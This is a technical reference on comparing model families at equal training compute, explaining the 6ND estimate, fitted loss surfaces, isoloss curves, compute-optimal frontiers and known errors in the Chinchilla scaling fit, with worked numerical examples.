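# Comparing model families at equal training compute using isoloss curves and compute-optimal configurations

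## Model size, training tokens and training compute

Training a neural network takes a lot of arithmetic, or compute, and the amount a developer can afford limits how well the network will perform. Researchers who propose a new design therefore want to know whether it uses compute better than existing designs. Testing this directly is difficult because the same compute can train a large network on a little data or a small network on more, and two designs seldom do best with the same balance. One remedy is to draw curves of equal performance over network size and amount of training data for each design, find the point on each curve that takes the least compute, and compare designs only at those points. Most of the evidence on this method comes from language models, so the definitions below follow the usage in that field.

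### The quantities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used web text in which 16.2 billion words came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. At every position in a text, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The loss, L, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next, averaged over text held out of training and measured in nats. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2.0 nats per token corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², about 13.5%, for the correct token, and a loss of 1.9 nats corresponds to about 15%. Because text can't be predicted perfectly, the loss levels off well above zero, and differences of a few hundredths of a nat between good models matter.

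Model size, N, is the number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Most are in large matrices, but some are in the embedding table, which converts each token into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues excluded embedding parameters from N, whereas Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) included them in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Training tokens, D, is the number of tokens processed during training, so a text processed twice counts twice.

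Training compute, C, is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) used in training. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* follows the usual convention of counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOPs. It notes that some measuring software counts the pair as one and so reports half the total.

A model family is a set of models of different sizes that share an architecture and training recipe. The type of layer and the algorithm that updates the parameters, for example, stay the same across the family, while other choices vary, mainly the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D).

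### Why training costs about 6ND

The standard estimate of training compute comes from counting the operations that one matrix performs on one token. A matrix that turns P input numbers into M output numbers has P × M parameters. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so each parameter multiplies one input and the product is added to a running total. The forward pass, in which the network produces its prediction, therefore takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2PM operations for this matrix and token.

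Training then works backwards through the network to find out how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. This backward pass needs two more multiplications of the same size at every matrix. One yields the gradient for the matrix's own parameters, which the training algorithm uses to update them. The other yields the gradient for the matrix's inputs, which the layers before it need for their own calculation. Each costs 2PM operations, so the backward pass costs 4PM and the whole step 6PM. Summing over all matrices and all tokens gives

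C ≈ 2ND + 4ND = 6ND.

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of How To Scale Your Model, gives this derivation and describes what it omits. The main omission is the compute for attention, the operation that a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) uses to relate the tokens of a text to one another. This compute grows with the length of the text and involves no parameters of its own. For a typical transformer, the ratio of omitted to counted compute is the text length divided by eight times the width of the network, or about 6% for texts of 2,048 tokens and a width of 4,096. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a fuller count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters.

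The rule fails when a model uses a parameter more than once per token, or does no arithmetic with it. Epoch AI's examples are image networks, which apply the same small filter all over a picture, and embedding tables, where looking up an entry takes no arithmetic.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Once C is fixed, N and D cannot both grow, because D ≈ C/(6N). Doubling the model halves the number of tokens it can train on. How much this matters depends on how the loss responds to each, and for that a fitted formula helps. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 training runs from a plot that Hoffmann and colleagues had published and fitted

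L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658,

where N includes embeddings. The constant is the irreducible loss, E, which would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to its limited training. Call the transformers that this formula describes family X. A budget of 6 × 10²² FLOPs then allows, among other things, the following.

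| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss of family X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 trillion | 10,000 | 2.211 |
| 10 billion | 1 trillion | 100 | 2.063 |
| 23 billion | 440 billion | 19 | 2.053 |
| 100 billion | 100 billion | 1 | 2.087 |

The smallest model has a size term of 0.357 nats, which further training cannot reduce. Training on ten trillion tokens has already lowered its training term to 0.037 nats, so more data would improve the loss by almost nothing. The largest model has a size term of only 0.072 nats, but each token takes so much compute to process that the budget runs out early, leaving a training term of 0.197 nats. The best split is the one at which moving a little compute between model size and training tokens no longer lowers the loss.

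These losses are extrapolations, since the budget is twenty times the largest in Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-budget experiments. The shape of the curve is not in doubt, however, because they trained models of many sizes at each of nine budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs and found a clear minimum in loss at an intermediate size every time.

### Equal parameters, equal tokens, equal compute

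In an invented family Y, each parameter is as effective as five in X, but Y needs four times as many training tokens to learn the same amount. The loss of Y at (N, D) therefore equals the loss of X at (5N, D/4). E and both exponents stay the same, while the two numerators become 275.39 and 3462.81. Suppose also that the training compute for Y is 6ND, as it is for X.

| Parameters in both | Tokens in both | Compute (FLOPs) | Loss of X | Loss of Y |
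|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 100 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 2.175 | 2.237 |
| 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 2.063 | 2.050 |
| 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 1.974 | 2.000 |

When models from both families have 10 billion parameters, X has the lower loss after 100 billion training tokens, but Y has the lower loss after 1 trillion. When both are trained on 1 trillion tokens, Y has the lower loss at 10 billion parameters, but X does at 100 billion. An experimenter who matches parameters can therefore favour either family by choosing the training length, and one who matches tokens can do so by choosing the model size. This can happen unintentionally if the experimenter uses the sizes and token counts customary for one of the families.

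Matching compute alone does not settle which family is better. Each row of the table matches compute, but it also makes both families divide the budget between parameters and tokens in the same way, and two of the three rows show X ahead. When each family can use its own best division, Y reaches a lower loss at every budget. At 6 × 10²² FLOPs, X does best with 23 billion parameters and 440 billion tokens, at a loss of 2.053, and Y does best with 5.1 billion parameters and 2.0 trillion tokens, at 2.043. Y can match any loss X reaches by using a fifth of the parameters and four times the tokens, which takes four-fifths of the compute.

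A looped transformer sends each token through the same block of layers several times, which makes the network deeper without adding parameters. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) trained 116 models with one, two, four or eight passes through the block. According to their fit, a looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes performs about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, given the same tokens. But training the looped model takes about as much compute as training an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters, because each pass takes as much compute as a pass through new layers. When each family divided the same compute budget between parameters and tokens in the way that suited it best, the four-pass models had a loss 0.05 to 0.08 nats higher than the ordinary ones, at budgets between 4.64 × 10¹⁷ and 2.15 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

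*Parcae* (2026), another study of looped models, found that more passes and fewer tokens gave a lower loss at equal compute, which seems to contradict the result of Schwethelm and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the *Parcae* experiments also held model size fixed, at 140 million and 370 million parameters. An unlooped model of fixed size can use extra compute only by training on more tokens, and it soon gains little from them. In the experiments of Schwethelm and colleagues, the unlooped model could also grow. The *Parcae* result is relevant when the number of parameters is limited, for instance because the model must fit in a phone's memory. If training compute is the only limit, the result of Schwethelm and colleagues is relevant, because a cap on parameters puts the family that benefits more from greater size at a disadvantage. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) warned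 that any single cost measure can mislead, and called parameter count the most problematic because it is a poor guide to capacity when architectures differ.

### The formal statement of a fair comparison

The question for the rest of this reference is therefore: which family reaches the lower loss for the same training compute when each uses its own best division of that compute? A precise version appears in *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a study from high-energy physics whose networks identify the particles behind jets, the sprays of debris in a collider. It treats the comparison as one optimisation nested inside another:

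min over families A of { min over N, D, s, b, η of L_A(N, D, s, b, η) }, subject to Q_A(N, D, s, b) ≤ Q_max.

Here s is the shape of the network (its width relative to its depth), b is the batch size (the number of examples used for each parameter update), and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Q_A is the amount of a resource, here training compute, that a model of family A uses, and Q_max is the budget.

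For each family separately, the inner minimisation searches over sizes, token counts, shapes and training settings to find the lowest loss the family can reach within the compute budget, Q_max. The outer minimisation then compares these losses across families. Only Q_max must be the same for every family, so the numbers of parameters, tokens and training steps can differ.

For a single family the study splits the inner search into two levels:

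L*(C) = min over (N, D) with cost C of { min over b, η of L(N, D, b, η) }.

Choosing the best pair of model size and token count for training compute C requires first finding the best batch size and learning rate for each pair. Otherwise, a badly chosen learning rate can make a good model size look poor and move the apparent optimum.

The physicists compared networks trained only to classify jets with networks that also learned four auxiliary tasks, such as tracing where each particle track began. At a given compute budget, the multi-task networks did best with more parameters and fewer jets than the classification-only networks, so a common size would have put one of the two at a disadvantage. The physicists therefore compared each at its own best configuration, and the multi-task networks had the lower classification loss throughout the range studied.

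Nobody can search every configuration, so the inner minimum has to be estimated from a limited set of runs, and a more carefully tuned family gains an advantage unrelated to its architecture. For *ArchSpace*, a public platform for testing new language-model architectures, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ask for results at five budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs, because a gain at one budget may not carry over to another. All runs use the same data and tokenizer. Contributors can train four to six model sizes at each budget, or use less compute by training one model per budget with the established family's best settings. Wang and colleagues base the choice on how far the new architecture departs from the established one and how much compute the contributor has. The single-model option assumes that the two families share an optimum, which is reasonable for a small modification but hard to defend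 for a family like Y.

### Where the method comes from

Kaplan and colleagues modeled how loss depends on model size, data and compute, using transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that the best model size grew with training compute C as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, so ten times the compute required a model more than five times as large but less than twice the data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, some as large as 16 billion parameters, and obtained exponents close to 0.5 for both. By their estimate, ten times the compute should be used for roughly three times the parameters and three times the tokens. They reached this result with three estimation methods and confirmed it by training Chinchilla, which outperformed Gopher, a model four times larger trained with the same compute.

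Part of the disagreement came from training settings. Kaplan and colleagues had used one learning-rate schedule for all runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this understated how well shorter runs could perform. Later work also pointed to how embeddings and the network's last layer were treated. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reviews these explanations, tests Hoffmann and colleagues' result against several kinds of perturbation, and finds that its guidance still holds.

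Both teams mainly asked how to allocate compute within one model family. Researchers have since applied the same fits to many others, so families can now be compared. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) covers networks that predict the forces between atoms, and reports exponents near 0.5 for several architectures. *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (2026) draws isoloss curves for jet classifiers. Within language modelling, *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) fits a separate compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens for each of three architectures. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that for xLSTM, a recurrent architecture, the optimal model size grows with compute as C^0.575 and the optimal token count as C^0.424. The number of tokens per parameter should therefore fall as xLSTM models get larger, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found it roughly constant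 at about 22 for transformers.

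## How isoloss curves are constructed

An isoloss curve joins all the pairs of model size and training tokens at which a model family reaches the same loss, as a contour line on a map joins places of equal height. A single training run gives the loss for only one pair, so researchers train models of many sizes on varying numbers of tokens. They then fit a smooth surface to the losses and solve for the pairs at which the surface equals a chosen loss.

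### Training the grid

The runs have to vary model size and token count separately. In *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a regular grid for models that read molecules written as text. They trained eight sizes, from 1 million to 650 million parameters, each on 100 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 3 billion tokens, which gave 32 runs for each of five ways of writing a molecule. Hoffmann and colleagues combined their fixed-budget runs with another set, in which they trained each size for four different lengths, the longest sixteen times the shortest. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that most of those that reported the number of data points behind a fit had fewer than 50.

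The learning rate usually falls during a run, and the model does best if the decay ends when the training tokens run out. Hoffmann and colleagues lowered theirs tenfold along a cosine curve, and the final loss was noticeably worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. Each run on the grid therefore needs a schedule that ends at its own token count. Reading intermediate losses from one long run per model size takes less compute but understates how well shorter runs perform, as Kaplan and colleagues' readings did, because the learning rate is still high at those points. An isoloss curve drawn from these readings overstates the number of tokens needed. *Scaling Collider Event Generation with Residual-Quantized Tokens* (2026), a study of models that simulate particle collisions, used mid-run losses from 18 runs and advises caution for this reason.

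Final losses also vary by chance. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) examines a public dataset that includes repeated runs at 18 settings. The repeats typically differed by 0.027 nats, but at three of the settings they differed by 0.17 to 0.36 nats. For family X, an error of 0.027 nats at 1 billion parameters and 25 billion tokens would move the curve at that point by about a quarter of the token count. Fitting one surface to all the runs averages out much of this noise.

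### Fitting the loss surface

The usual formula for the surface is the one already given for family X, with its five numbers left open:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Hoffmann and colleagues motivated the loss formula by comparing a trained model with an ideal predictor, whose loss is E. The size term, A/N^α, is the gap between that predictor and the best possible transformer with N parameters. The training term, B/D^β, is the further gap left by training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample. A and B scale the two gaps, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. In family X, doubling the parameters cuts the size term by 21%, and doubling the tokens cuts the training term by 22%.

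In practice, E is whatever floor fits best, and Xu and colleagues note that it also absorbs effects such as limited context length and imperfect optimisation. The formula also assumes that the training term depends on D alone, so training on less data raises the loss by the same amount for large and small models. *Skaling* (2026) tests an alternative that couples N and D, and on one large grid of runs this roughly halved the error within the range of the data. The simple formula remains the standard choice, and researchers have adapted it to other model families. *Parcae*, for example, fits it to looped models by counting N as the parameters a model would have if every pass used new ones.

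To find the five numbers, Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithm of each predicted loss with the logarithm of the observed one. They penalised the difference, r, with the Huber loss, which measures how badly the formula fits and should not be confused with the loss of a model:

r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) if |r| > δ.

Because the errors are measured in logarithms, r = 0.01 means that the prediction is about 1% off. The chosen value, δ = 0.001, makes the penalty grow with the square of the error up to 0.1% and linearly beyond that. A run that the formula misses by 10% then counts about ten times as much as one it misses by 1%. Under squared errors it would count a hundred times as much, and a few outliers could distort the whole surface. When Hoffmann and colleagues tried a larger δ, the surface followed the small runs too closely and predicted larger ones poorly.

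No formula gives the best values of the five numbers directly, so an optimiser called L-BFGS searches for them. It adjusts a starting guess to reduce the fitting error until it can't improve any further, and different guesses can lead to different results. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore started it from every combination of five values each for α, β and log E and six each for log A and log B, 4,500 starting points in all, and kept the best result. Searching over the logarithms of E, A and B keeps all three positive.

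In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a simpler search. Once α and β are fixed, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so least squares finds the best values of all three at once. Only α and β then need a search, so they can try a dense grid of values. Their version penalises squared errors, so they usually remove outliers from real data first.

### Solving for a target loss

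With the five numbers known, the curve for a target loss ℓ follows by algebra. Setting L(N, D) = ℓ and rearranging gives

B/D^β = ℓ − E − A/N^α.

The right-hand side is how large the training term may be if a model with N parameters is to reach ℓ. Solving for D gives the isoloss equation:

D = [B/(ℓ − E − A/N^α)]^(1/β).

This has a solution only if the expression in round brackets is positive, which requires a model larger than

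N_min = [A/(ℓ − E)]^(1/α).

A model of size N_min would reach ℓ only with unlimited data, and a smaller one never would. Likewise, no model, however large, reaches ℓ with fewer than D_min = [B/(ℓ − E)]^(1/β) tokens. On a plot with model size on the horizontal axis and tokens on the vertical axis, the isoloss curve drops steeply beside a vertical line at N_min, bends, and flattens out above a horizontal line at D_min.

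For family X and a target of 2.0 nats, the excess loss ℓ − E is 0.1828. The limits are

N_min = (482.01/0.1828)^(1/0.3478) ≈ 6.9 billion parameters,

D_min = (2085.43/0.1828)^(1/0.3658) ≈ 123 billion tokens.

A model with 70 billion parameters has a size term of 0.081 nats, which leaves 0.101 nats for the training term. The isoloss equation then gives 620 billion tokens. The same calculation for other model sizes gives other points on the curve.

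| Parameters | Size term | Training term | Training tokens | Compute, 6ND (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.160 | 0.022 | 38 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 20 billion | 0.126 | 0.057 | 3.0 trillion | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| 70 billion | 0.081 | 0.101 | 620 billion | 2.6 × 10²³ |
| 280 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 298 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| 1 trillion | 0.032 | 0.150 | 210 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

Gopher's configuration, 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, lies almost exactly on this curve. Near the limits, reducing either parameters or tokens requires a proportionally much larger increase in the other. A model with 7 billion parameters, just above N_min, would need about 10¹⁷ tokens. At the other end, going from 280 billion to 1 trillion parameters reduces the tokens needed by fewer than 90 billion.

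Xu and colleagues plot compute against model size. To get compute, they solve for D as above and multiply by N, leaving out constants such as the 6 in 6ND. Each isoloss curve then reaches its lowest compute at an intermediate model size. For family X at 2.0 nats, compute falls from 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs at 10 billion parameters to 2.6 × 10²³ at 70 billion and then rises again, so the configuration that needs the least compute, which the next section derives, lies somewhere in the middle of the table.

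### Curves without a formula

One can also draw a curve directly from the measured losses. This involves interpolating between runs to find the token count at which each model size reaches loss ℓ, then joining these points across sizes. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) shows empirical isoloss curves from 34 models trained on 400 million distinct tokens and 37 trained on 1.5 billion, varying in size and number of passes over the data.

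Interpolated curves can follow shapes that the formula rules out. The formula only allows loss to fall as training continues, but in the same study, the loss of models trained on 100 million distinct tokens rose at around 200 passes through the data and then fell again. However, interpolation can't estimate loss outside the grid of runs, and the error in each run distorts the curve near it.

### Errors in the original fit

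Besiroglu and colleagues, whose coefficients family X uses, tried to replicate Hoffmann and colleagues' parametric fit. They took the position of each point in the published plot from the graphics file and converted its colour into a loss, accurate to about 0.01. This gave them 245 runs. They excluded five that had very few tokens per parameter and unusually high losses, then fitted the rest with the same Huber loss and starting points as Hoffmann and colleagues. The standard errors are 0.03 for E, 0.02 for each exponent, 125 for A and 1,293 for B.

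The original coefficients fitted these runs much worse, partly because of rounding. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated β as 0.2849 but printed 0.28, which raises the training term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues found the unrounded values in comments in the paper's source files, and using them removed most of the discrepancy. The rest arose because Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it, which made the loss so small that the optimiser stopped before reaching the minimum. They have since confirmed the mistake.

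Early stopping also explains why the original confidence intervals were far too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by repeating the fit on random samples of the runs, but the optimiser stopped near its starting point each time, so the results were almost identical. They gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent relating the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues obtained an interval about 50 times as wide and calculated that the original precision would have required about 600,000 runs, while Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. The original fit also implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, while the corrected fit gives about 20, which matches the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla.

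How much these errors matter for an isoloss curve depends on how far the curve is from the data. Solving each set of published coefficients for D gives the following token counts.

| Fit | 1 billion parameters, loss 2.5 | 70 billion parameters, loss 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, rounded | 36 billion | 434 billion |
| Original, unrounded | 25 billion | 296 billion |
| Replication without the five outliers (family X) | 25 billion | 620 billion |
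| Replication with the five outliers | 26 billion | about 4 trillion |

The smaller model would take about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, well within the range of the experiments. The three fits other than the rounded one give nearly the same result for this model, but they differ by roughly a factor of ten for the larger one. A loss of 2.0 is far from the data, since even the largest fixed budget only gets family X to about 2.22. The curve for 2.0 is a useful worked example, but its exact position is very uncertain.

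### Where the construction fails

A grid can contain many runs and still leave the surface undetermined if they all have similar numbers of tokens per parameter. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, analysed this problem. Suppose that every run uses k tokens per parameter, so that D = kN, and that α equals β, which is nearly true of family X. The formula becomes

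L = E + (A + B·k^−α)/N^α,

and the runs can determine only the sum in brackets. With k = 20 and α = 0.35, k^−α is about 0.35. Raising B by 1,000 and lowering A by 350 therefore changes none of the predictions for these runs. An isoloss curve crosses the line D = 20N at a single point. Runs along that line can locate the point, but they can't show how many extra tokens would make up for a smaller model, which is the main thing the curve is for. If α and β differ slightly, the data do separate A from B in principle. But the ill-conditioning of the fit, which measures how strongly small errors in the losses can disturb the coefficients, grows with the inverse square of the difference, and in family X the difference is only 0.018.

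Kricheli and colleagues derived a test that researchers can apply before training, based on how much k^−β varies across the planned ratios. Of 24 published designs, 11 passed. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, passed easily, while a design with ratios of 20, 40, 100 and 200 failed. Most of the failures missed the target by less than a factor of four, so their fits determine the split between A and B only weakly but are not useless. In experiments with models of 5 million to 77 million parameters, grids that did not tie tokens to parameters predicted unseen losses better than fixed-ratio grids in 97.3% of comparisons.

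Drawing contours far beyond the data is risky even with good coverage of ratios. In *Skaling*'s tests on one full grid, the standard formula's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. Predicted losses can be too high or too low. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026) reports that four audio models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters all reached lower losses than the fitted surface predicted, so isoloss curves from that surface would have overestimated the training needed to reach a given loss.

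Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much extrapolations can differ between fits that match the data equally well. They took four published sets of runs, including the one that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, and fitted each from 3,125 starting points. They then searched for other coefficients that matched the runs at least as well and compared the extrapolations at 20 tokens per parameter, up to 300 times the largest training compute. Depending on the dataset, equally good fits gave compute estimates for the same loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of this spread came from incomplete optimisation, because the original fits had fitting errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. But in a synthetic example, two fits within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75. Isoloss curves extrapolated this far are therefore better drawn as a band of possible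 curves than as a single line.

The limits of a curve are especially sensitive to error when an exponent is small, because N_min is proportional to (ℓ − E)^(−1/α). For family X, 1/α is about 2.9, so a 1% error in ℓ − E changes N_min by about 3%. For the most common way of writing molecules, Xu and colleagues estimated α at 0.0171. The same error could then change N_min by almost 80%, even though their fitted surface matches the measured losses to within 0.01 on average.

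In *ABRA*, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained six image diffusion models with 60 million to 2 billion parameters. They ran each size once at a constant learning rate and measured the loss at intervals up to about 400 image tokens per parameter. Because the learning rate never fell, an unfinished decay schedule did not distort the early losses. But when they fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with the Huber loss and a grid of starting points, the data could not identify the coefficients, and they reported no result from it. They instead interpolated the losses within each run and fitted a separate curve of loss against compute for each number of tokens per parameter. The lowest loss came at about 200 tokens per parameter, and other methods that avoided fitting the full loss surface gave similar answers.

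Their simpler fits of the lowest loss at each compute budget suggest why the full surface failed. These losses are squared errors, so they are not in nats. The fitted floor is 0.387 with the smallest model included and 0.005 without it, yet the two fits agree to within 0.01 from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOPs. The loss falls by only about a tenth over that range, which is too little to tell whether the models are approaching a high floor quickly or a low one slowly. Excluding the smallest model changes the best number of tokens per parameter only slightly, from 186 to 199. It changes an isoloss curve much more, because the curve's equation contains ℓ − E, where E is the floor. No model of any size could reach a loss of 0.35 with the higher floor, but a large enough model could with the lower one.

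## Finding the efficient frontier of one family

Every isoloss curve has one configuration that reaches that loss with the least compute. The efficient frontier is the line through these points. Researchers can derive it from a fitted loss surface using calculus or estimate it directly from training runs, but they disagree about which method is more reliable.

### The point of tangency

On a plot with log N (model size) on the horizontal axis and log D (training tokens) on the vertical axis, all configurations with the same compute lie on a straight line with a slope of −1, because C = 6ND gives log N + log D = log(C/6). More compute moves the line up and to the right. An isoloss curve falls steeply near N_min and levels off towards D_min, so its slope passes through −1 exactly once. At that point, a compute line touches the curve without crossing it. Lines for smaller budgets never reach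 the curve, and lines for larger budgets cross it twice, once at a model that is too small and once at one that is too large. The touching point is therefore the configuration that reaches the loss with the least compute, and that loss is the lowest that amount of compute can reach.

The slope of the isoloss curve comes from comparing small percentage changes. Adding 1% to N lowers the loss by about 0.01 × αA/N^α, and removing 1% from D raises it by about 0.01 × βB/D^β. At the tangent point the two effects cancel, so

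αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

On family X's curve for 2.0 nats, a model with 20 billion parameters is too small to be compute-optimal. Adding 1% to its parameters reduces the tokens it needs by 2.1%, so total compute falls. At 280 billion parameters, adding 1% reduces the tokens needed by only 0.36%, so a smaller model would use less compute.

The condition also fixes how the excess loss divides. The size term makes up a share β/(α+β) of it, and the training term makes up the rest. For family X at 2.0 nats, the excess loss of 0.1828 splits into 0.0937 and 0.0891, which gives

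N = (482.01/0.0937)^(1/0.3478) ≈ 47 billion parameters,

D = (2085.43/0.0891)^(1/0.3658) ≈ 880 billion tokens.

This configuration takes 2.5 × 10²³ FLOPs, about half as much as Gopher's configuration on the same curve. A model with 70 billion parameters takes only 5% more than the minimum, because the curve and the compute line stay close together near the point where they touch.

### The frontier in closed form

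Replacing D with C/(6N) in the tangency condition and solving for N gives the formulas that Hoffmann and colleagues published:

N*(C) = G·(C/6)^a and D*(C) = (1/G)·(C/6)^b,

where a = β/(α+β), b = α/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

Putting these back into the loss formula gives the lowest loss at each budget:

L*(C) = E + K·(C/6)^−γ,

where γ = αβ/(α+β) and K = A·G^−α + B·G^β.

On log axes, N*, D* and the excess loss are all straight lines against compute. A large β means that extra tokens reduce the training term quickly, so more of any new compute should go into parameters; likewise, a large α means that more should go into tokens. Because 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β, the loss always falls more slowly with compute than with either N or D alone.

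Family X has a = 0.5126, b = 0.4874, γ = 0.1783, G = 0.1196 and K = 1,968. Its frontier includes the following points.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.8 billion | 60 billion | 2.306 |
| 6 × 10²² | 23 billion | 440 billion | 2.053 |
| 2.5 × 10²³ | 47 billion | 880 billion | 2.000 |
| 10²⁵ | 312 billion | 5.3 trillion | 1.912 |

Ten times the compute removes about a third of the excess loss, and halving the excess takes about 49 times the compute. The best number of tokens per parameter falls slowly, from 22 at 10²¹ FLOPs to 17 at 10²⁵, because a is slightly above one half.

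If α and β were equal, that ratio would be constant. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that this is true of current language models because general properties of the transformer and its loss function fix both exponents at 1/3. That would make a equal to 1/2 and γ equal to 1/6, and architecture and data would change only the coefficients. Their formula fits the runs behind family X and a separate set of models called Farseer. Their account is a hypothesis, but family X's values of a = 0.513 and γ = 0.178 are close to its predictions.

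### When the cost per token is not proportional to size

The constraint that Hoffmann and colleagues start from is more general than 6ND. It allows any cost function of N and D, and the same geometry applies, except that lines of equal cost may bend. Let e_N be the percentage rise in cost when N rises by 1%, and e_D the rise when D does. The slope of an equal-cost line is then −e_N/e_D, and the tangency condition becomes

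αA/(e_N·N^α) = βB/(e_D·D^β).

Both e_N and e_D equal 1 when C is 6ND or a constant multiple of it. A constant multiple therefore changes the compute needed to reach a given loss, but not the best configuration for that loss. A fixed amount of extra compute per token changes both. Suppose that family X needed extra arithmetic on every token equal to that of 20 billion more parameters, whatever the size of the model. The configuration that reaches 2.0 nats with the least compute would then have about 69 billion parameters instead of 47 billion, and about 630 billion tokens instead of 880 billion. The optimum shifts toward a larger model because each token takes more compute and a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach the same loss.

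If the compute per token grows as N^ρ, the frontier exponents become a = β/(α+ρβ) and γ = αβ/(α+ρβ). For family X, raising ρ from 1 to 1.1 lowers γ from 0.178 to 0.170. So if two families had identical loss surfaces but the compute per token of one rose slightly faster with size, their frontiers would diverge as budgets grow.

The training compute of small networks can also differ from 6ND for a simpler reason, which is that training doesn't compute the gradient for the raw inputs. The first layer therefore skips one of its three matrix multiplications. *How to scale your HEP ML models* accounts for this by using (6N − 2dw)D for its toy networks, where d is the number of inputs and w is the width of the first hidden layer. As a network with several hidden layers widens, the saving becomes a smaller share of the total, so compute at fixed D grows a little faster than N.

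Sometimes redefining N restores the proportionality. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. It defines N as the number of non-embedding parameters active for a token, so it can keep C = 6ND.

### Three estimators

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the frontier of their transformers in three ways.

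The envelope method uses training curves to find which run has the lowest loss at each level of compute. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" applied it to models from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, with four training lengths per model size. The paper smoothed and interpolated each curve, recorded which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute values, and fitted power laws to the model sizes and token counts of those runs. Every selected point came from the last 15% of its run, when the learning rate had almost finished falling, so the envelope relied on nearly final losses. The method's main limitation is that it can select only model sizes included in the experiment, so the best size rises in steps that the power law has to smooth out.

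The second method uses isoFLOP curves, which plot loss against model size at fixed compute. For each of nine compute budgets, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a parabola to the final losses against log N and took its lowest point as the best model size. They then fitted a straight line to the nine best sizes on log axes to get the exponent a. When they repeated the procedure on two other datasets, they got exponents of 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for code.

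The third method fits the loss surface to all final losses and applies the closed forms above. *How to scale your HEP ML models* applied all three methods to jet classifiers, so the table shows the exponent a for both fields.

| Estimator | Language models | 10th to 90th percentile | Jet classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope of training curves | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 | 0.52 ± 0.01 |
| IsoFLOP parabolas | 0.49 | 0.462 to 0.534 | 0.55 ± 0.02 |
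| Fitted surface | 0.46 | 0.454 to 0.455 | 0.49 ± 0.03 |
| Fitted surface, corrected | 0.513 | about 0.49 to 0.54 | |

The published surface fit gave a smaller optimal model than the other two methods. For Gopher's compute budget, its estimate was 40 billion parameters, compared with 67 billion from the envelope. The corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, which defines family X, gives 72 billion, so most of the gap arose because the optimiser stopped too early, not because of the method.

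Hoffmann and colleagues also tested the frontier directly by training two models at 10²¹ FLOPs with the same ratio of depth to width. One had close to 2.86 billion parameters, the optimum from their envelope, and the other had close to 4.68 billion, the optimum from the earlier law of Kaplan and colleagues. The smaller model ended with the lower loss. Family X's optimum at this budget is 2.8 billion parameters.

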